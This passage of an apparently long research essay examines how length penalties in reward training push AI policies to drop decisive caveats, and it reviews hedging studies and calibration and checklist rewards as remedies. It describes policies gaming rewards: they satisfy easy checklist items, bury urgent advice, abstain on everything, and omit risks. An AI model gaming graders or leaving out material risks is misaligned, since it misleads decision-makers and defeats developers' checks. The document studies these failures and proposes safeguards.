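Omitting the same caveat from every proposal may not change how the manager ranks them. If all three plans need someone to run them at a similar cost, and no proposal mentions this, the manager overestimates each plan by about the same amount. But if plan A, the new booking system, needs a full-time administrator and the phone calls take only an hour a week, the omission favours plan A.

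### When silence is bad news

Economists have an optimistic theory that buyers can infer what a seller leaves out. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know the seller has counted the apples. The seller may stay silent but can't lie. Buyers can conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". A label of "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven. The seller knows buyers reason this way, and so discloses the true number.

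Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal facts about a product. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains this "unraveling" argument step by step. The firm with the best news discloses it, so silence now suggests news that is less than the best. The firm with the next-best news then has a reason to disclose too, and so on.

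If a different self-interested seller had written each plan, plan C's seller would say that it carried no risk. Plan B's seller would then admit to the 10% risk, so that nobody suspected a larger one. Only plan A's seller would stay silent, because they would gain nothing by speaking. The manager would take that silence to mean a cost of 4.8 and choose plan B.

Most of the theory's assumptions fail when a caveat is missing because of training. Grossman's seller knows what is in the box, but a policy may never have identified the risk that a new booking system could fail. Grossman also assumes that buyers can check every statement after the sale at no cost, which lets the seller guarantee it. Buyers can check a diamond's weight this way, but not a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "This plan carries no serious risk" is closer to the doctor's claim, and a policy can write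 it about plan A as easily as about plan C.

Disclosure must also be free for the seller, whereas a length penalty lowers the writer's reward for every token. Suppose two proposals leave out costs of 4 and 4.8. A reader who knows both figures, but not which belongs to which proposal, deducts the average of 4.4 from each. Disclosing the cost of 4 would improve that proposal's standing by only 0.4, so a writer who loses more than that by adding the sentence will leave it out.

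Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something, which he acknowledges is an extreme assumption. Readers of AI proposals often can't tell when a caveat is missing. The sender may also not know what the audience wants, a case that *Silence is Safest* examines. For example, the caveat "Both studies took place in cities" is bad news for a rural clinic and fairly good news for an urban one, and the AI may have no information about which kind of clinic is asking.

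The comparison with sellers fails most seriously on motive. Sellers disclose because they want a good price and expect buyers to be suspicious. Training instead reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly, and the graders tested so far often didn't lower a score for an omission. Once training has finished, a manager's suspicion can't change how the policy tends to write. But if developers train on readers' choices, readers who keep rejecting proposals with no stated limits could lead a later reward model to penalise such omissions.

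Until that happens, general suspicion doesn't help the manager choose between the plans. Deducting 4.8 from every proposal that mentions no risk leaves plans A, B and C at 5.2, 3.2 and 1.2, so plan A still comes first. An equal deduction, like an equal omission, can only change whether the manager acts at all.

People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback, and a manager who replaces a booking system once a decade gets very little.

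Limited space weakens disclosure even when the seller is strategic and the buyer is suspicious. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the facts. The seller can then report the most favourable ones, and the buyer learns only that the rest are no better than the least favourable fact reported. Suppose five facts about a plan rate 9, 8, 7, 2 and 1, and there is room for three. The manager reads the facts rated 9, 8 and 7, and would read the same about a plan whose facts rated 9, 8, 7, 7 and 6.

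### How readers respond to length and hedges

Length can affect a reader's trust even when the extra words add nothing useful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers that language models had given to exam and trivia questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The explanations came in three lengths and expressed low, medium or high confidence. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a statement of confidence.

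People trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest. If people read proposals the same way, a padded plan has an unearned advantage over a short one.

The stated confidence also strongly affected trust. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability of being right, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested, including GPT-5, conveyed their confidence poorly in words by default, though careful prompting helped.

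Better-matched wording didn't improve people's own answers to the exam questions, because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted. A manager choosing among plans can pick plan B if they doubt plan A. Caveats may therefore help people more when they choose among proposals than when they answer exam questions, provided that there is a good alternative to choose.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured what people did after reading a hedge. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four of which were right. For two groups, the researchers added hedges to a random half of the AI's answers.

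| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal ones had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant.

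The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Hedges helped mainly because the AI was wrong so often. In the first-person group, they raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% on questions the AI got wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% on questions it got right. At those rates, random hedges would stop helping once the AI was right about 74% of the time. Hedges that reflected real doubt could still help above that rate.

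Participants in the first-person group were about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), and did better on both than people whose AI never hedged. The hedges may have made them warier of the AI in general. That wariness worked in this experiment because people could look up the answer, but a manager usually can't look up whether a booking system will fail in a particular clinic. The manager needs to know about plan A's specific risk to choose correctly among the three plans.

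First-person hedges also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. A developer who trains on users' preferences could therefore remove hedges that were helping those users.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) estimates how often people rely on confident mistakes, using a game like Zhou and colleagues' trivia game about capital cities but with bilingual participants. Participants relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time.

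Rathi and colleagues then multiplied the reliance rate by the share of each model's confident answers that were wrong. The resulting risk of relying on a confident mistake ranged from 7.5% for GPT-4o in English to 55% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the reliance rates come from geography questions and the error rates from exam questions. The calculation also assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often.

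### One decisive caveat or a long list

A proposal can also contain too many caveats. Suppose the proposal for plan A lists ten, including the 40% risk, and a busy manager takes in only two of them at random. The manager then misses the risk 80% of the time, for an average loss of 1.44. A short proposal that stated only that risk would avoid this loss.

The manager would make the same choice without plan B's caveat. If only plan A's risk is disclosed, the plans appear to be worth 5.2, 8 and 6, and the manager correctly picks plan B, though they slightly overestimate its value. So a penalty that removed nine minor caveats and kept the decisive one would improve the decision.

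A length penalty can't be relied on to keep the caveats that would change the reader's choice, because a caveat's effect on the score may have little to do with its importance to the reader. Whether a caveat is decisive also depends on the other plans. If plan A's apparent value is 3 above plan B's true value, disclosing a risk that lowers A's expected value by 1 wouldn't change the choice, but disclosing four such risks would. A policy that writes only the proposal for plan A has no information about the plans the manager will compare it with.

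Readers may also discount hedges that appear often. Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o hedged far more often in Japanese than in English when they asked it to express its confidence. But bilingual readers were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, which offset the benefit of the extra hedges. Languages differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that frequency causes readers to discount hedges. In the medical experiment, a few participants thought that the AI hedged to avoid liability, and a reader who believes that has little reason to look for a real risk.

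*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) provides stronger support for short proposals. In the study, 148 IBM employees read AI-written biographies in which about 43% of the claims were false. Some readers saw the false claims highlighted as doubtful, while others saw them removed or made vague. Readers then judged whether a statement about the biography's subject was correct.

| Version of the biography | Correct judgments | Trust in the AI (out of 5) |
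|---|---|---|
| Original text | 78% | 3.22 |
| False claims highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| False claims removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| False claims made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

Removing the false claims or making them vague led to significantly better judgments than highlighting them. Neither change led to significantly different judgments than the original text, but both raised trust. A writer who knows a claim is false should therefore usually delete it instead of adding a warning.

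This result doesn't justify deleting caveats, though. Do and Geyer made the text more accurate by removing errors that human annotators had identified, but deleting plan A's risk would make the proposal less accurate. They also marked each removal with "[..]", so readers knew something was missing, whereas a policy that has learned to omit a caveat leaves no such mark. Even with the marks, readers didn't rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete.

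### From reward to choice

None of these studies measures both how a reward changes the caveats in a proposal and how that change affects a person's choice. Steyvers and colleagues changed the length and confidence of explanations by prompting, and Kim and colleagues inserted hedges into finished answers. Lamparth and colleagues trained policies with a length penalty, but no people chose among the results. Wen and colleagues came closer, but their evaluators judged whether answers were correct rather than choosing among plans with different risks.

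The links that researchers have tested make harm plausible, but multiplying their effects wouldn't give a reliable estimate, because the experiments used different models, tasks and readers. Also, as in the three-plan example, even a large loss of caveats can leave a choice unchanged if the omitted costs are similar. To measure the harm, researchers would have to train policies under different rewards, have them write rival plans with known risks, and record which plans people picked and what those plans were really worth.

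## What keeps needed caveats in without padding the answer?

A good remedy keeps the length penalty from removing specific caveats without also protecting boilerplate. At a penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens, the clause about two small studies loses 0.52 points. A 0.6-point bonus for any expression of caution would offset that loss, but it would do the same for "results may vary, so consult a professional," which is about as long. Lowering the length penalty would also help both.

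### Rewards for an honest probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and then its probability of being right, q. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared part is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right:

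| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

If p is the true chance of being right, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². It is highest when q equals p, and it is higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier score alone, the model could get a perfect result by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence. Some other scoring rules have this problem even with the reward for correctness. Under a logarithmic score, a model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

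Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with background paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

| Training and instructions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 92 |
| Same, told to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 224 |
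| RLCR, no written analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 113 |
| RLCR with written analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 249 |

Asking for an analysis more than doubled the length but hardly improved calibration. The RLCR reward produced most of the improvement and added about 21 tokens. On six other datasets, the full method had an average calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for ordinary training, but the model was still often overconfident on these unfamiliar tasks.

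Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, reward the model for declining to answer when it is too unsure. Under their method, Reinforced Hesitation, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ. Answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and about 91% when λ is 10. Telling models about the penalty wasn't enough. Across 11 models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested, most abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the prompt threatened a penalty of 100. Training did change the behaviour of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics:

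| λ in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The mild penalty nearly halved the errors and lowered right answers by one point. The heavy penalty lowered right answers by about 26 points and reduced errors by fewer than 9 points, which makes sense only where a mistake does great harm.

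A policy can exploit this reward by abstaining too much. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with λ at 20 answered "I don't know" to everything. A length penalty would increase the incentive to abstain, because abstaining takes few words. If a real answer loses c points for its extra length, the confidence threshold for answering rises to (λ + c) / (1 + λ). With λ at 1 and c at 0.2, the model should abstain below 60% confidence instead of 50%.

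Both methods need an answer key. A proposal such as "Send reminders by text message" has none, but it may contain checkable claims, such as an effect reported in a published study. Reinforced Hesitation would suit those claims better than whole proposals. A policy would earn 0 for answering that it had no figure for rural clinics and lose λ for inventing one.

Neither reward scores the reasons a model gives for its doubt. In RLCR, the written analysis affects the reward only through the confidence number that follows it, so a model could write the same analysis every time without lowering its reward, as long as the number stayed accurate. Both rewards encourage a model to state how unsure it is, but they give no credit for mentioning a condition or a rival option.

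### Hedges that match the model's consistency

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) train a model to hedge without using an answer key. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, has the model answer each training question ten times. For each answer, a second model estimates what share of the other answers don't contradict it. That share determines the hedge, with "possible" for 40–55%, "likely" for 55–70% and "very likely" for 80–90%. They then train the model to imitate its answers with the hedges added.

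A score of 1 means the wording matched the model's consistency perfectly, and 0.5 means the two were unrelated. Before training, three models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and at most 0.59 when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty. After training with hedges worked into the sentences, they scored 0.71 to 0.79. In tests of one model, the share of right answers fell by at most 3.6 points.

A word such as "likely" adds almost nothing to an answer's length, and it isn't boilerplate if it changes with the model's uncertainty. This method therefore largely preserves caveats about degrees of uncertainty without padding the answer.

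However, consistency is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. If the model writes "about a fifth" in all ten drafts of the clinic proposal, the method will rate the figure as certain, although it comes from two small studies. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still be confidently wrong, and they tested only short factual questions. On the hardest set, one trained model described 54% of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". It got only about 22% right, so the doubt was justified, but a manager would have little use for a recommendation labelled that way.

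The fine-tuning uses no reward that the model could exploit, but later reinforcement learning could undo it. Suppose the tuned model hedges 99% of the time and a reward model scores answers 0.5 points lower when they include the hedge. At a beta of 0.1, the odds formula gives 99 × exp(−5), or about 0.67 to 1, so the optimal policy would hedge only 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning can also make the ten drafts more alike without adding knowledge, which would make the method assign more confident wording. Developers would therefore have to tune the hedges after other training, or repeat the tuning.

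### Removing the penalty on doubt

Developers can also repair the reward model. Fein and colleagues used the same method for hedging as for length, removing a direction from the reward model's internal state. To find the direction, they averaged the internal states for plain quiz answers and for the same answers with their stock hedge in front, and subtracted one average from the other. The reward model then scores each answer from the new state:

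new state = h − (h · d) d

Here h is the original state and d is the direction, scaled to length one.

Before the repair, hedging a correct answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

The repaired models' preference for hedged wording also depended more on whether they could answer the question. On exam questions that Skywork-Llama-8B could answer, its preference for the plain correct answer over the hedged one fell from 99.7% to 65.4%. On questions it got wrong, the preference fell from 98.6% to 33.7%. Across all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets, the repaired models usually preferred plain wording on questions they could answer. On questions they got wrong, they usually preferred hedged wording in 18 of the 20.

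The repair removes most of the penalty on doubt but doesn't reward useful doubt. A length penalty still lowers the score for the words a hedge adds. The repair also helps boilerplate, because the stock hedge is close to boilerplate. Nobody has shown that the same direction affects a sentence such as "both studies took place in cities".

The strength of the correction also matters. In a related correction for the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high", removing the full component raised the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, removing the full component lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half of the component left the correlation unchanged.

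A policy could exploit an overcorrected reward model by hedging everything. Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy against the repaired models, so the size of this risk is unknown. The repair could also replace one bias with another.

### A list of what the proposal should mention

A grader can reward specific caveats over boilerplate if it has a list of the limits that matter. Fox and colleagues found that listing the facts first also helped rank complete medical notes above incomplete copies. On notes held back for a final test, a method that listed and checked facts scored 0.79 on that comparison, while the best ordinary judge scored between 0.53 and 0.65 in three runs.

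To turn this into a reward, someone would list the conditions, risks, gaps in the evidence and rival options that could change the reader's decision, and give each a weight. This should happen before the policy writes anything, so that the drafts don't influence the list. A grader would then check the proposal for each item:

reward = score + weights of the items stated − length penalty

If the weight for the two small studies is 1, the clause adds 1 point and its length subtracts 0.52, so including it raises the reward by 0.48. "Results may vary" matches no item, so it only lowers the reward. Nobody appears to have trained a policy on exactly this reward, but it is close to the checklist rewards that developers already use.

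The list of facts to check for has to be selective. Fox and colleagues tried a simple method that checked for about 62 unvetted facts per consultation. It flagged 98.7% of complete notes as incomplete, because no real note contains that many facts. Its coverage score still ranked complete notes above incomplete ones about as well as the more careful method did. But if that score were used as a training reward, it would reward a policy for including all of those facts in every note.

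Grading the items by importance would help, but graders need clear instructions. When Fox and colleagues had two models rate importance without written criteria, they agreed barely more than chance would predict, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With written criteria, agreement rose to 0.66, although that test also used a different pair of models and different items.

Writing the list is harder for a business plan than for a medical note. Fox and colleagues could extract facts from a transcript, but the clinic manager's question doesn't mention the studies or the age of the phone records. The policy shouldn't write the list, because it would probably omit the same risks that it omits from its proposals. An expert could write it, or a separate model with access to the studies and the clinic's records. Developers could also build training prompts around known limits. For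 example, they could supply a folder with two small urban studies and an old contact list, then check whether the proposal mentions both problems.

Some medical evaluations already combine a checklist with a charge for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes the adjustment for HealthBench Professional:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000)

At 63 characters, the clause about two small studies would lower the score by about 0.2 points out of 100, but it would add 5 points if it satisfied a criterion with 5% of the total weight.

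*MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system tuned for this test. Answers under 2,000 characters scored lowest, averaging 0.47, while those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 0.68. The developers attribute the low scores to the loss of content that the criteria required. They told the system to cut filler but never to drop drug doses, time windows, warning signs or alternative diagnoses. Average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters and the score improved. Because this was a change to the prompt, anyone who knows which caveats matter could try it without retraining a model.

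Checklist rewards don't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training with a checklist reward cut the average answer from 683 tokens to 364, and training with human-written checklists cut it to 425. According to the paper, shorter answers can still exploit a reward in other ways.

### Credit for a claim only with its limits

A policy can exploit a checklist by satisfying easy items and ignoring the important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this incentive before any training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how an ordinary checklist reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

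They then trained Qwen3-4B on this reward. Its answers became four times as long, and its score on the kind of checklist used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians wrote to check whether the answer made the right decision for the patient. In one case, the advice to call an ambulance came more than 2,000 characters into the answer. Shortening the answers by 42% barely improved the score on the physicians' criteria, so length wasn't the main problem.

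The paper's remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group has a failure clause that cancels the credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. With this reward, the score on the physicians' criteria was 36.8, well above 26.0 but still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

For the clinic, one group could require both the size of the effect and the fact that it comes from two small urban studies. Version B would then earn nothing for "about a fifth fewer missed appointments", because it doesn't mention the studies. A failure clause could cancel the credit if the proposal mentioned the limits only in general terms, or only after a page of unrelated advice. Version C's disclaimer couldn't make up for leaving out the studies.

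Large groups of criteria would make learning difficult. If a policy meets each of four criteria half the time, independently, it meets all four only once in 16 tries. Adding a missing caveat helps only when the other three criteria are already met, which happens one time in eight. Pairing each claim with its most important limit would avoid much of this problem. A policy could still make up for failing one group by doing well on others, because the groups' scores are added together.

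The grader is another weak point, because it might accept "the evidence is limited" in place of a mention of the two urban studies. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often three stronger judges all disagreed with the training grader when it newly marked a criterion as met. In a medical run with a weak grader, that rate rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

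*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a checklist harder to exploit by leaving out random criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria before training starts. A policy might also list every conceivable risk to raise its chance of matching a checklist item. A length penalty discourages this, as does a penalty like FORK's for unnecessary sentences.

### A separate field for caveats

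A proposal could put its recommendation in one field and its conditions and alternatives in another, with the length penalty applied only to the first. Developers already penalize a model's reasoning and its final answer differently, so they should be able to do the same for parts of an answer. RLCR is a partial precedent because the model writes its answer, its analysis of uncertainty and its confidence in separately marked sections.

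The exemption covers all words in the field, regardless of content. A policy could fill the field with stock warnings or move ordinary advice there to escape the penalty. A cap of perhaps 60 tokens would limit the padding, but the reward would still need something like the list of material limits to favour useful caveats over filler.

One advantage of a required field over free text is that an empty field is easy to see. If the policy has to write either a serious limit or "no serious limits found", leaving out the risk becomes a false statement that a grader can check against the list, whereas ordinary prose may contain no such statement.

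Damani and colleagues evaluated their marked sections without human readers, and the reader experiments in the previous section placed expressions of doubt in the body of the answer, so neither shows whether people would read a separate field. A test could give managers the three clinic plans, with plan A's 40% risk either beside the recommendation or in a separate field, and record how many still chose plan A. If many chose it when the risk was in the field, it would be safer to keep the decisive caveat in the same sentence as the claim it limits and use the field for the rest.

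### Tests of the trained policy

Any of these remedies could work in theory and fail in training, so developers need to examine what the trained policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend comparing length, confidence and flattery with and without a correction, and reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the scores. The comparison doesn't always need a full training run, since best-of-n selection or a short run of reinforcement learning can reveal some of the changes with less compute.

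For proposals, the test should include prompts with known limits, such as the folder of urban studies and old phone records. Developers could count how many of those limits appear in each policy's proposals, and count stock disclaimers separately. They should also report stated confidence separately for right and wrong answers, because an overall average can hide misplaced doubt.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a check that needs no outside judge. They put the checklist in the policy's prompt, collect its answers, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without the checklist. If the gap is small, the policy has largely learned to do unprompted what the checklist asks for. In four training runs, the gap tracked the stronger judges' scores, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. With a weak grader, the training reward kept rising until about the end of the run,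 although the stronger judges' scores had peaked midway. The gap stopped narrowing around when those scores peaked, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

Testing a policy can prevent the release of one that has stopped writing needed caveats, though it doesn't reward the policy for writing them. The tests can also become a target. A developer who trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best caveat count is running best-of-20 on that count, and may select a version that does well only on those prompts. Testing the selected version on held-out prompts, with different plans and different kinds of limits, would show whether the improvement carries over.
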